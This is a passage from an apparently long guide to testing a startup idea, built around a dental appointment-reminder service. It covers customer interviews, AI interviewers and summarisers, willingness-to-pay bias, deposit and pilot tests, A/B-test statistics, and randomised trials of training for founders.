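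Fitzpatrick concludes that people who haven't looked for a solution won't buy one. That is too strict for the dental example, because a receptionist may have wanted a better system for years without being allowed to choose one. He also relies on experience from his own companies and from founders he has advised, not on experiments. Still, the better questions take no extra effort to ask, and the answers contain facts that the founder can sometimes check, for example against a software invoice.

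The founder can describe the reminder service in the last few minutes, once the owner has explained how the practice works. The founder should disregard any praise at this point. If the owner asks for a feature, the founder should ask what it would let the practice do. MTV once asked Fitzpatrick's company for analytics, so the company built an elaborate statistics dashboard. MTV's staff ignored it and kept calling every Friday to ask for a report by email, because Fitzpatrick had not understood why they wanted the figures.

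The founder should record the conversation if the customer agrees, or at least write down the customer's own words. If an owner says "We lose maybe two slots a week" and the founder writes down only an interpretation, such as "severe no-show problem", nobody can tell a month later how much the note exaggerates. On the day of the interview, the founder should also mark each written assumption as supported, contradicted or not discussed, with the quote that justifies the mark.

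### How many interviews are enough

The formula for catching an intermittent bug also works for interviews. If 30% of customers have a problem and the founder interviews five at random, the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Customers with the problem | 5 interviews | 12 interviews | 20 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 88% |
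| 30% | 83% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.98% | Almost 100% |

Five interviews are a good way to discover common problems, provided that people mention them, but they are far too few to measure how common a problem is. If two of five owners have a problem, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all owners who have it runs from 5% to 85%.

Many researchers stop interviewing at *saturation*, the point where further interviews produce nothing new, but reaching it can take many interviews. Deng and colleagues studied interviews with homeowners about replacing windows and doors, using a model to extract the distinct customer needs from each transcript. A sample of 24 interviews produced about 110 needs, or between four and five per interview, whether a professional or an AI asked the questions. All 139 of the AI's interviews together produced 238 needs, so the 115 after the first 24 still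 added about one new need each.

The number of new needs depends on what counts as new. Four of the ten most common needs in the study were versions of wanting an affordable replacement, such as "cost-efficient window and door replacements". Merging such near-duplicates would make the number of new needs level off sooner. Many of the needs found late were probably also rare. The most common need that came up only in the AI's interviews had just eight mentions.

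A founder can stop when more interviews are unlikely to change the decision, even if the list of customer needs is incomplete. Hearing nothing new in the last three interviews is weak evidence of this, because a problem that affects 20% of customers has about a 50% chance of not coming up in three interviews.

### When the founder expects a particular answer

In STVP's *The customer development process transcript* (2024), a talk at Stanford, Blank imitates founders who have spoken to 20 people and declare they are ready to launch. Twenty interviews can all share the same error if the founder interprets every answer as agreement.

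A founder who has read the model's advice is particularly likely to bias the interview. After reading that missed appointments are a major pain point, the founder will probably ask more about them than about anything else. If an owner calls them "a bit annoying", the founder may write down "pain point confirmed". The interview then seems to be independent evidence for the model's claim, although the claim influenced both the questions and the notes.

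Blank saw something similar in his 2026 Stanford class, where all eight teams used AI, including to write customer questions and summarise interviews. The teams spoke to 978 people, about 122 per team. Yet *Lean Launch Pad 2026 @ Stanford* (Blank, 2026) reports that they understood their customers less deeply than he expected and changed course late.

This is a teacher's impression, without a comparison group. Blank mainly blames the polished prototypes that students could now build in hours, which they mistook for evidence that customers wanted the product. But in *AI and Teaching* (2026), written earlier in the course, he also complains that relying on ChatGPT had made the students' insights worse.

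The simplest protection is to hold a few interviews before asking a model for its conclusions. If it is too late for that, the founder can still take these precautions:

- Before the first interview, write down how many of the practices must have acted on the problem for the assumption to survive.
- Start with a neutral question, such as what took up the most time at the front desk last week, and note whether missed appointments come up without a prompt.
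- Give the transcripts to someone who hasn't read the model's advice, and let that person score them first.

Researchers use similar safeguards. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, a study of interviews conducted by a bot, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two analysts read the same three transcripts of follow-up conversations with the participants. The analyst who had never met the participants went first, so that the other's memories of them would have less influence.

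A second reader helps more if the questions both readers answer about the interview are factual. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two people rated how specific interview answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The two raters gave the same rating only 53% of the time, although 94% of their ratings were within one point. Two readers would probably disagree even more about how frustrated a dentist sounds, and less about whether the dentist paid for reminder software.

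### Letting an AI conduct the interviews

An AI can now hold a spoken conversation with a real customer, which is very different from simulating a customer. When Blank's students compared simulated interviews with their real ones, half of the simulated ones had no basis in reality, according to Poets&Quants' *The man who disrupted entrepreneurship education says AI just disrupted him* (2026).

The study by Deng and colleagues provides the strongest evidence for AI interviewers. They randomly assigned homeowners to either an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions or a fixed list of questions, and recruited a separate group for professionals to interview.

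| | AI interviewer | Fixed questions | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews completed | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $33 | $163 |
| Minutes the customer spoke | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Distinct needs found in all interviews | 238 | 188 | 109 |

The AI covered more topics than the professionals in three of four parts of the interview, and its interviews were about as detailed as theirs overall. A fixed list of questions produced far fewer customer needs for about the same money, so follow-up questions evidently help. Customers sounded more positive and energetic with a human interviewer.

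Some of the measures suit an AI. The researchers counted topics from a list based on the interviewers' instructions, so an interviewer scored higher by working through it. A professional who spent ten minutes on one surprising remark would score worse. Models also did the scoring, and the professionals' customers were not randomly assigned.

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to text-chat interviews with either an AI or a human, about asking for help with their studies. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computer. Interviews with the AI averaged 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers. Students interviewed by the AI wrote 65% more text in total, but their answers were slightly less specific, at 3.6 against 3.8 out of 5. That difference could be due to chance, but the study was so small that the true gap could be as large as 0.7. Five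 of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did.

The researchers also had to discard four AI interviews from the first day because the system malfunctioned, repeating questions and once producing long passages unrelated to the interview. A founder should therefore read the first few transcripts before having the AI interview more customers.

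Zhang and colleagues analyzed an AI interviewer's behavior turn by turn. The bot, a 2025 OpenAI voice model with a short prompt, interviewed 15 students about AI tools. Only 21 of its 428 turns (4.9%) asked for an example or more detail about an answer. It was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns with questions contained more than one, and students often answered only the first. The bot also endorsed opinions. When a student suggested that AI could help train new employees, it replied that this could "definitely speed up learning processes".

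Deng and colleagues used a newer model on a commercial interview platform, which may explain why their interviews went better. The bot's habits would be harmful in a customer interview, because praising automatic reminders invites the customer to agree. Five of the 15 students felt more comfortable or willing to share with the bot, without a person judging them, but one admitted feeling less need to go into depth.

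*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them when follow-up questions aren't crucial. The founder should personally conduct the first dozen interviews with dental practices, where follow-up questions are crucial because the founder doesn't yet know what to ask about. An AI could then ask 100 more practices about whatever those interviews revealed. This would cost about $3,300 at the price in Deng and colleagues' study, though busy dentists may charge more for their time than homeowners do.

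### Errors in AI summaries

An AI summary of interviews can be wrong even if the interviews went well. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot five sets of health research documents, mostly interviews, and asked it for themes with supporting quotes. On average, 58% of the quotes in its summaries were made up. Copilot also took most of its material from the first two or three pages, although some sets were more than 150 pages long.

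The researchers also couldn't find about 15% of the quotes used in the original human analyses. Missing data may explain some of those, since one dataset contained only 15 of the study's 54 interviews. Their *Correction* (2025) replaces the tables of quotes but doesn't state whether the 58% changes.

The test dates from September 2024, and its design made errors likely. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) objects that Copilot received a whole set of documents at once and had to do every step of the analysis from one prompt. De Paoli recommends giving a model less material at a time, splitting the analysis into steps, and improving the instructions after checking each result.

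A real quote can still support a false conclusion. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a model and human researchers sometimes chose the same quotes from interviews about medical care, but the model often generalised too far from them. In *LLM-TA* (2025), a model summarised interviews with parents of children with a heart defect. The model overemphasised rare, dramatic experiences and made a theme of money worries that parents had hardly mentioned. In the dental interviews, a model could take one owner's story about a morning when nobody turned up and conclude that "practices regularly lose whole mornings".

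Models seem to do better with narrow questions. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) reports a test in which a model decided whether each interview mentioned a given topic. The model found three topics in 10, 21 and 15 interviews, and the original researchers had found them in 9, 22 and 15. But the model had 23 transcripts and the researchers had 30, so the similar totals don't show that they chose the same interviews.

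The founder could ask a model one yes-or-no question about one transcript at a time, such as "Has this practice paid for reminder software?", and require a word-for-word quote to support the answer. A text search then shows whether the quote exists, and reading the lines around it shows whether the model understood it. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) recommends requiring such quotes. Before relying on a model for three of the study's five discussion groups, the researchers analysed the other two by hand and found that their results largely matched the model's.

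Summarizing a dozen interviews saves the founder little time. In Deng and colleagues' study, customers typically said about 1,400 words to the professional interviewers. At that length, twelve interviews contain about 17,000 words of answers, which the founder can read in just over an hour.

### What twelve dental practices revealed

Suppose the founder interviews 12 practices where the receptionist still phones patients. The manufacturers' websites list automatic reminders as an optional extra for most booking programs, so the founder assumes that these practices haven't bought it. The founder also assumes that owners care enough about missed appointments to change how they work. These are the marks the founder sets beforehand, with invented results:

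| Assumption | Mark set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practices that phone patients have no automatic reminders | At least 6 of 12 have none | 2 of 12 |
| Owners care enough to change how they work | At least 6 of 12 paid for something or changed their routine in the past year | 8 of 12 |

The founder rejects the assumption about reminders. If half of such practices had no reminders, a random sample of 12 would include two or fewer without them only 2% of the time. Ten of the practices already have a product that the founder would need to replace.

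Seven of those ten who still phone had tried text reminders and switched them off, because patients replied to change their appointments and nobody read the replies. "They text back and it goes nowhere," one receptionist said. This problem wasn't in the model's advice, and the founder hadn't thought to ask about it.

The interviews are consistent with the assumption that owners care, but a result of 8 out of 12 means the true share of such practices could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. They also give a rough cost for reminder calls. If a receptionist spends five hours a week on the calls at $20 an hour, they cost about $430 a month. The $99 price looks cheap by comparison, but an owner who has to pay the receptionist anyway saves money only if the practice can use those hours for something else.

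The founder therefore changes the service so that it also answers patients' replies and reschedules their appointments. The price stays at $99, and the pass mark stays at five sales out of 40. The 40 should not include any of the 12 practices, because the founder designed the new version around their complaints.

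## Testing whether customers will pay

Eight of the 12 practices had spent money or changed a routine to reduce missed appointments, but the founder hasn't yet asked anyone to pay for the new service. Surveying a few hundred owners about whether they would pay $99 a month would be quick and cheap, but more would say yes than would actually pay.

### How much people overstate what they would pay

*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. To measure it, researchers need to find out how much a product is really worth to someone. In one method, each participant names the highest price they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone who named at least that price must buy the product at the price drawn. Participants do best to name their true maximum, because a higher answer could make them overpay and a lower one could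 make them miss a bargain. The researcher compares these answers with the prices people name when they don't have to buy anything.

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21%. The bias was larger for specialty goods, which take unusual effort to choose. Their statistical model predicts that people asked directly what they would pay will overstate the amount by 9% for everyday goods and 28% for specialty goods.

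*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, reports a median ratio of stated to actual payments of only 1.35 across 28 studies, which included public goods. The average was 2.6 because of a few extreme results, one as high as 25. People are commonly believed to overstate values by a factor of two or three, and an earlier meta-analysis had put the factor at about three.

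*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies and found that people said they would spend almost twice as much as they actually spent, according to the *Quality Assurance Magazine* article "Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story". Hu warned that the true gap could be larger, because many of the "real" purchases took place in experiments that only imitated shopping.

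Even a 21% overstatement would lead the founder to count about twice as many buyers as there are. Suppose again that the amounts practices would pay are normally distributed, with an average of $60 a month and a standard deviation of $34, so that 12.5% would pay $99. If every owner overstates by 21%, anyone who would really pay $82 or more will say yes to $99, and that is 26% of practices.

The founder can't correct for this by dividing the answers by a fixed number, because the bias varies too much between products and these studies mostly involve consumers, not businesses. Better questions may help, since Penn and Hu found that the bias depended on whether researchers warned people about overstating or asked them how certain they were of their answers. The evidence on question formats conflicts. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options, but Schmidt and Bijmolt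 found more bias when researchers inferred a price from such choices than when they asked people for one directly.

### When intentions predict sales

Market researchers often ask people how likely they are to buy a product, on a scale from "definitely will not buy" to "definitely will buy". Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, reviews 60 years of research and concludes that the answers predict sales, but imperfectly. For example, someone who sincerely plans to buy a car may not buy it because they lose their job. Less often, someone who had no plan to buy a car does so because their old one breaks down.

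Purchase intentions can help forecast sales of existing products. In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Kumar and Morwitz (2000) combined several forecasts based on intentions. Their combined forecasts had errors about one-third lower than forecasts that extended past sales.

In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that people were less likely to follow through on plans to buy really new products than on plans to buy improved versions of familiar ones, and the difference grew with time. Most of the practices interviewed already had text reminders, so the reminder service is closer to an improved version, but the founder still has no past sales to compare with their answers.

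### Sign-up pages and buttons for missing features

The founder could test demand for the reminder service in several ways. The costs below assume that advertising costs $8 per web page visitor.

| Test | What a practice gives up | Cost to the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up page | An email address | $3,200 for 400 visitors |
| Button for a missing feature | A click | Almost nothing, once the service has users |
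| Deposit | $20 until launch | $3,200 for 400 visitors |
| Service delivered by hand | $99 a month and access to its calendar | About five hours a week for each practice |
| Paid pilot | $99 a month and staff time to change a routine | $4,000 for 40 pitches |
| A/B test | Whatever the page asks for | About $75,000 to detect a one-point difference |

A sign-up page describes the service and its price, and invites visitors to leave an email address to hear about the launch. It shows whether the offer interests the people who see it, but leaving an address takes almost no effort. Some visitors will sign up out of curiosity, and a competitor may sign up to follow the founder's progress.

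The visitors may also differ from the rest of the market. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google Ads deliberately shows ads to people likely to click on them. A link in an online group for dentists who like new software would attract enthusiasts. The founder can ask visitors how they remind patients now and count the practices that still phone separately.

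A company that already has users can add a button for a feature it hasn't built and count the clicks. Suppose the founder later has 200 subscribers and wonders whether to offer reminders in Spanish. A button labelled "Send in Spanish" would test customers' interest while they are working. But some people will click a new button just to see what it does, so the first week's count will probably be too high. The founder can reduce this problem by showing a short description after the click and counting only the practices that then ask to join a trial. The description should say that the feature doesn't exist yet.

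### Deposits, refunds and the law

A $20 deposit shows that someone will pay something, but it is much less than $99 a month. A refundable deposit is weaker evidence than a non-refundable one, because the customer can change their mind without losing money. A pre-order, where the practice pays for the whole first month in advance, is stronger evidence than a deposit. Discounts weaken any of these tests. If the page offers the first 50 customers half price, it tests demand at $49.50.

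Before visitors enter their card details, the page should state that the service isn't ready, when the founder expects to launch it and how to get a refund. This will put off some people who would buy a finished product, so the test may understate demand. But hiding that the service isn't ready would be dishonest and could be illegal. It would also make the result less useful, because the founder would learn only how many people pay when they believe the service already exists.

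The founder should not spend the deposits before launch, and should return them without being asked if the launch date passes or the project ends. Otherwise, a failed test could leave the founder in debt to the people who paid them.

The law depends on the country, the product and the buyer. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule on internet orders requires sellers of goods to have a reasonable basis for the shipping date they promise. Sellers who can't meet that date must let customers cancel and get a refund. In the European Union, consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days. Neither rule applies to a dental practice that orders software, because the US rule is limited to goods and the EU rule to consumers. Contract law and laws against deception still apply, so the lawyer who checks the privacy question should also read the page.

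### Delivering the service by hand

The founder can also sell the service before writing any software. The founder could personally read patients' replies and reschedule their appointments for three practices that each pay $99 a month. This shows whether the practices use the service and pay again in the second month. It also reveals cases the founder might not have thought of, such as a mother who answers one message on behalf of two children.

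At five hours a week for each of three practices, the founder would work 15 hours a week for $297 a month, so the test is a poor guide to costs. It may also overstate the quality the software would provide, because a careful person will understand replies that software would get wrong. Some practices may be paying for the founder's personal attention.

The founder shouldn't pretend that a computer is doing the work. Patients' replies may contain health information, so the practices need to know who reads them and agree on how to protect them before the first message arrives.

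### Paid pilots

In a paid pilot, customers use a working version for a fixed period at the normal price. Testing the founder's original claim, that at least 5 of 40 practices will pay for the first month, requires this kind of pilot. A pilot requires more commitment than a deposit, because the practice pays the full price and the receptionist has to change how she works.

The first customers are often enthusiasts who forgive faults that later customers won't. Choosing the 40 practices at random from the register reduces this problem, but the ones that agree to buy will still be the keenest of the 40.

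A first payment also doesn't show how long a practice will stay. The pass mark of five sales is based on the assumption that each subscriber brings in $800 after the cost of serving it. If a practice brings in $80 a month after costs, it has to stay for ten months on average to reach that amount. The founder should therefore track renewals, and shouldn't count a practice that stays only because it got a discount.

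### Twelve deposits from 400 visitors

The founder starts with a page that asks for a $20 deposit, because this doesn't require working software. If half of the practices that pay a deposit later subscribe, each deposit is worth 0.5 × $800 = $400 on average. Advertising costs $8 a visitor, so the pass mark is the break-even point, where 8 ÷ 400 = 2% of visitors pay a deposit.

Of 400 visitors, 12 pay, a rate of 3.0% with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The result is promising but inconclusive, because the interval includes rates below the pass mark. If the true rate were exactly 2%, 12 or more people would still pay in about 11% of such tests.

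Another 400 visitors would cost $3,200. If 12 of them also paid, the interval for all 800 would run from 2.0% to 4.4%, with its lower end barely above the pass mark.

Calling the 12 practices first makes sense because some may not be real prospects. If three of the deposits came from a competitor, a student and a large hospital, only 9 of the 400 visitors would count, or 2.3%, with an interval from 1.2% to 4.2%. The calls also help to test the assumption that half of those who pay a deposit will subscribe. If only a third do, the break-even rate rises to 3%, which is the share of visitors who paid a deposit.

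Suppose instead that the first 150 visitors had paid nothing. That would be discouraging, but if the true rate were 2%, it would still happen with a probability of

0.98¹⁵⁰ = 4.8%

As a rule of thumb, if nobody in a group of n people buys, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 150 visitors, that is 2%, the founder's pass mark. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of getting no deposits from 150 visitors would be only about 1%.

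After the 12 deposits, the founder builds a simple version and offers it to 40 practices from the register, leaving out those that gave interviews or paid deposits. Six pay $99, and the pass mark was five. The confidence interval runs from 7% to 29%, so the true share could be below the 12.5% needed to break even. But two different tests on different practices have given encouraging results, so the founder can reasonably continue and watch how many practices renew.

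### Comparing two versions

The founder may also wonder whether "Fewer missed appointments" or "Stop phoning patients" is the better headline. An A/B test could answer that. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the current rate and d is the smallest difference the founder wants to detect. Kohavi and colleagues explain where the 16 comes from. For a result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, that difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The square of 2.8 is 7.84. Doubling it, because both groups have sampling error, gives 15.68, which they round up to 16.

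To detect an increase from 3% to 4%, the founder needs

16 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.01² = 4,656

or about 4,700 people in each group. At $8 a visitor, the test would cost about $75,000, which is far too much to spend on a headline. With 200 visitors in each group, the rate would have to rise from 3% to almost 10% before the test could detect it reliably. The founder should choose the headline from what owners said in the interviews and save A/B tests for a time when the page has many more visitors.

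A small test can easily produce a very large apparent improvement. Kohavi and colleagues describe one that the website GuessTheTest published in 2021. On the old page, 3 of 82 visitors took the desired action, and on the new page 12 of 75 did, a 337% increase in the rate. The difference was statistically significant, but Kohavi and colleagues had never seen an improvement close to that size in tens of thousands of tests. They calculated that a test this small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. They put the risk that the result was false at 63%, even assuming that a third of all tested ideas work.

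### SeaWorld's and Coop's tests of rounded buttons

*Power Analysis is Essential* describes companies' repeats of one such small test with far more people. The original study, published in 2023, reported that changing square web elements to rounded ones increased clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues tested rounded buttons on the website of the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando and on two online shops run by Coop, a Norwegian retailer.

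| Website | Users | Increase in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 919 visits | 55% |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million | 0.16% |
| Coop's building-supplies shop | 2.3 million | 0.29% |
| Coop's general shop | 2.0 million | 0.73% |

None of the three increases was statistically significant, and neither was the combined estimate of 0.21%. The websites differed from the original one, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

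A more likely explanation is that the original test was small and chance inflated its result. When an effect is small, a small test can reach statistical significance only if chance makes the effect look much larger than it is. If the true increase had been 2%, a significant result from the original test would have overstated it by a factor of about 28 on average.

The article also warns against using advertising platforms to compare two ads. In another experiment from the 2023 study, the two versions should have appeared equally often, but Google showed one 65,495 times and the other 83,331 times. Because Google chooses who sees each ad, the two audiences may have differed from the start. The founder would be safer sending all visitors to one address, having the website split them randomly into two groups, and checking that the groups are about the same size.

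### How often tested ideas succeed

Success rates for experiments at Microsoft, Airbnb and other large companies range from 8% to 33%, with a median of 10%. These rates are a useful starting point for judging any recommendation to change a website. Even successful changes usually have small effects. Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments over a year and a half, which together improved conversion by 6%. The average successful experiment improved it by 0.3%.

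Small tests make a low success rate a bigger problem because they miss more real improvements. If 10% of ideas work, 22% of apparent wins are false when tests detect 80% of real improvements, and 53% are false when tests detect only 20%.

Ulrich (2026) reports in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that, among ideas for products under $50 for college students, those from language models were seven times as likely as human ideas to rank in the top 10%. The ideas were ranked by what people said they would buy, not by actual purchases. The models' ideas were also less novel than the human ideas and more similar to each other.

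Ads offer more direct evidence, because researchers can count real clicks. According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*, ads from an AI system that had learned to predict which designs would perform well had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. Ads from another AI system, built only to produce attractive designs, reached 0.78%. The comparison involved only one designer, and people who click on an ad may not buy the product.

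*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports an A/B test of an AI-generated idea at a large consumer brand. The AI system had predicted that centred web forms with a soft shadow would have a conversion rate 3.8 times as high. The test found a statistically significant effect. So such a system can produce a useful idea, but we can't tell from one success how often its ideas work. An improvement as large as predicted would be extraordinary by the standards of Kohavi and colleagues.

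People may judge an idea differently once someone has carried it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers scored 43 completed research projects, some based on human ideas and some on AI ideas. The human ideas scored higher overall when the researchers counted each review separately, but the difference was not statistically significant when they averaged the scores for each idea. These were research ideas, so the result is weak evidence about products.

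Companies also sell AI systems that predict which version of a page will win an A/B test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) explains that their accuracy can be misleading because public collections of A/B tests contain mostly successful changes. A system that always picks the new version is right about 75% to 85% of the time on these tests, but it would be right only about 10% of the time at a company where 10% of ideas succeed. The developers of one AI prediction system tested it against real results for six weeks and reported mostly failures. The one setting that worked then gave an inconclusive result on new data.

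None of these studies gives a success rate for AI-generated ideas across many live tests. In Optimizely's *The agentic AI experimentation report*, 10.95% of experiments start with an agent's idea, but that figure doesn't measure how often those ideas work. Without such a rate, 10% is a reasonable first guess at the success rate for changes to an established website, whether the idea comes from a person or a model. A company that records where each idea came from and how its test ended can replace that guess with its own figure.

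## Whether testing first improves business results

By the time six practices have paid for the reminder service, the founder has spent $7,200 on the deposit page and the pitches and put in several months of work. The best evidence on whether this kind of testing leads to better businesses comes from four trials in Italy and Britain. Researchers taught some founders to work like scientists and compared them with founders who had ordinary business training.

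### Teaching founders to state and test hypotheses

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reported the first trial, which followed 116 Italian startups for about a year. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials, for a total of 759 firms. The Turin trial recruited technology startups, and the London one also admitted established small firms.

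In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned firms to two groups. Both had the same number of sessions with the same instructors and learned to use interviews, surveys and A/B tests. One early session covered the business model canvas, a one-page chart of a company's customers, product, costs and income. The comparison group used the chart to get an overview of their business and discuss it. The other group, called the hypothesis group here, also had to explain why their plan would create value for customers and write hypotheses that a test could contradict. In later sessions, the instructors told the hypothesis group whether their surveys and experiments tested those hypotheses.

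A London founder who sold consumer electronics, for example, theorized that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others simply as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks for up to 16 months, or nine months in London. The table shows how the hypothesis group differed from the comparison group.

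| Trial | Firms | Difference in share that abandoned the project | Difference in average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€6,999 |

The most reliable result is that the hypothesis group abandoned their projects more often. Roughly 39% did so, compared with 29% of the comparison group, and they gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. The hypothesis group had the higher rate in all four trials, and chance would rarely produce a difference this large in the combined data.

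The effect of testing on whether firms change direction is less certain. The researchers defined a *radical pivot* as a major change to a firm's customers or to what it offered them. In the first trial, the hypothesis group pivoted more often. An early draft of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making: Large Scale Replication and Extension*, reported that the hypothesis group pivoted less often. The published version found no clear difference in the average number of pivots, but the hypothesis group was 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 percentage points less likely to pivot more than twice. It makes sense that founders who test their ideas would change course once, for a good reason, but a new trial should confirm the pattern before anyone relies on it.

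The revenue figures need the most caution. Most of these firms were just starting and many earned nothing, while the most successful one took in €1.49 million. If that firm was in the hypothesis group, it alone added about €3,900 to the group's average, more than half of the €6,999 difference. The standard deviation of revenue was about €83,000, so a simple comparison of two groups of about 380 firms has a standard error of

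€83,000 × √(1/380 + 1/379) ≈ €6,000

A difference of €7,000 could then easily be due to chance. Camuffo and colleagues report that it is statistically significant (p = 0.03), which implies a standard error about half as large. They calculated the standard error by grouping firms with the same instructor and training, which can understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. The figures also measure revenue rather than profit, and leave out whatever founders saved by giving up a bad project early.

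### Is it good that more founders gave up?

Camuffo and colleagues suggest two ways the training could have changed founders' decisions. One is *methodic doubt*, a greater awareness of what could go wrong, which might make founders require a higher chance of success before building an idea. Suppose a founder requires at least a 25% chance and thinks the reminder service has a 30% chance. If methodic doubt raises the threshold to 35%, the founder drops the reminder service, and gives up altogether unless another idea meets the new threshold.

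*Efficient search* has the opposite effect. A founder with a theory of the problem can rank the ideas before working on any of them and start with one more likely to succeed. If it fails, the remaining ideas look worse, which would explain why the hypothesis group seldom pivoted more than twice. Since more founders in that group gave up, the researchers conclude that doubt influenced the decision to quit more than efficient search did. This explanation fits the results, but the trials did not measure anyone's threshold.

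Giving up more often improves results only if enough of the abandoned ideas were bad. The training led about ten more founders in every 100 to give up. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each of them would have gained $200,000 if the idea worked and lost $60,000 if it failed. If one of the ten ideas would have worked, the founders together avoided $540,000 in losses (9 × $60,000) and missed a $200,000 gain. If three would have worked, they avoided $420,000 in losses and missed $600,000 in gains.

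Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because nobody continued the abandoned projects. The researchers, writing for Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the research, argue that their method reduces both false positives and false negatives (good ideas that founders wrongly reject). The revenue results are consistent with that claim but too uncertain to rule out that founders dropped many good ideas.

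The trials also don't compare founders who test with founders who don't, because both groups learned how to run tests. The hypothesis group also learned to state a theory, derive a claim from it and judge the result against that claim. The researchers taught these steps together, so the trials can't show which ones mattered. A founder might get most of the benefit just from writing down what would count as failure.

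The training changed behavior only slightly. Research assistants scored each founder from 0 to 5 on how scientifically they made decisions. The average score was 2.2, and the training raised scores by 0.3 points. Either a small improvement makes a large difference to when founders give up, or the training influenced them in some other way. For instance, the instructors knew which group they were teaching and could have treated the groups differently, although the researchers supervised every session.

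### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Human instructors taught those founders how to test ideas. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when business owners get advice from an AI model and decide for themselves what to do with it.

Researchers recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from fast-food stalls to poultry farms, and gave a randomly chosen half access to a WhatsApp assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4. It usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide as a placebo, since earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides. Over the next two months, the researchers asked all the owners four times about their revenue and profits.

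On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), reports that the assistant made results nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial, and may have made them more than 15% better for those above it. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, so they didn't find the split by searching through many subgroups. The gain is less certain than the loss because, in the 2024 version, the confidence interval for the stronger businesses included zero and the one for the weaker businesses did not.

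The weaker owners asked questions as good as the stronger owners'. When Otis and colleagues trained software to tell the two groups apart by their messages, it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. It did no better with the assistant's replies. The average owner received about 24 suggestions, and the two groups seem to have acted on different ones.

Among weaker owners without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. Access to the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their particular business. One found an alternative source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

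This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant, not which advice each business followed. Weaker businesses may also have had less money to carry out a good suggestion properly. According to Columbia Business School, David Holtz, one of the researchers, mentions both telling useful advice from useless and knowing how to act on it.

Generic advice, such as cutting prices, can do harm. Suppose a shop buys milk for 60 shillings and sells it for 100. If the owner cuts the price to 90, the profit on each sale falls from 40 shillings to 30, so the shop has to sell a third more milk to earn the same profit. The owner could try the lower price for two weeks and count the sales. The trial didn't measure whether owners who tested the advice this way avoided the losses.

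*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) recommends giving the AI more information about the business, such as its finances and competitors, so that it can leave out advice that doesn't fit. It also suggests decision checklists, warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins, and a human adviser for high-stakes decisions.

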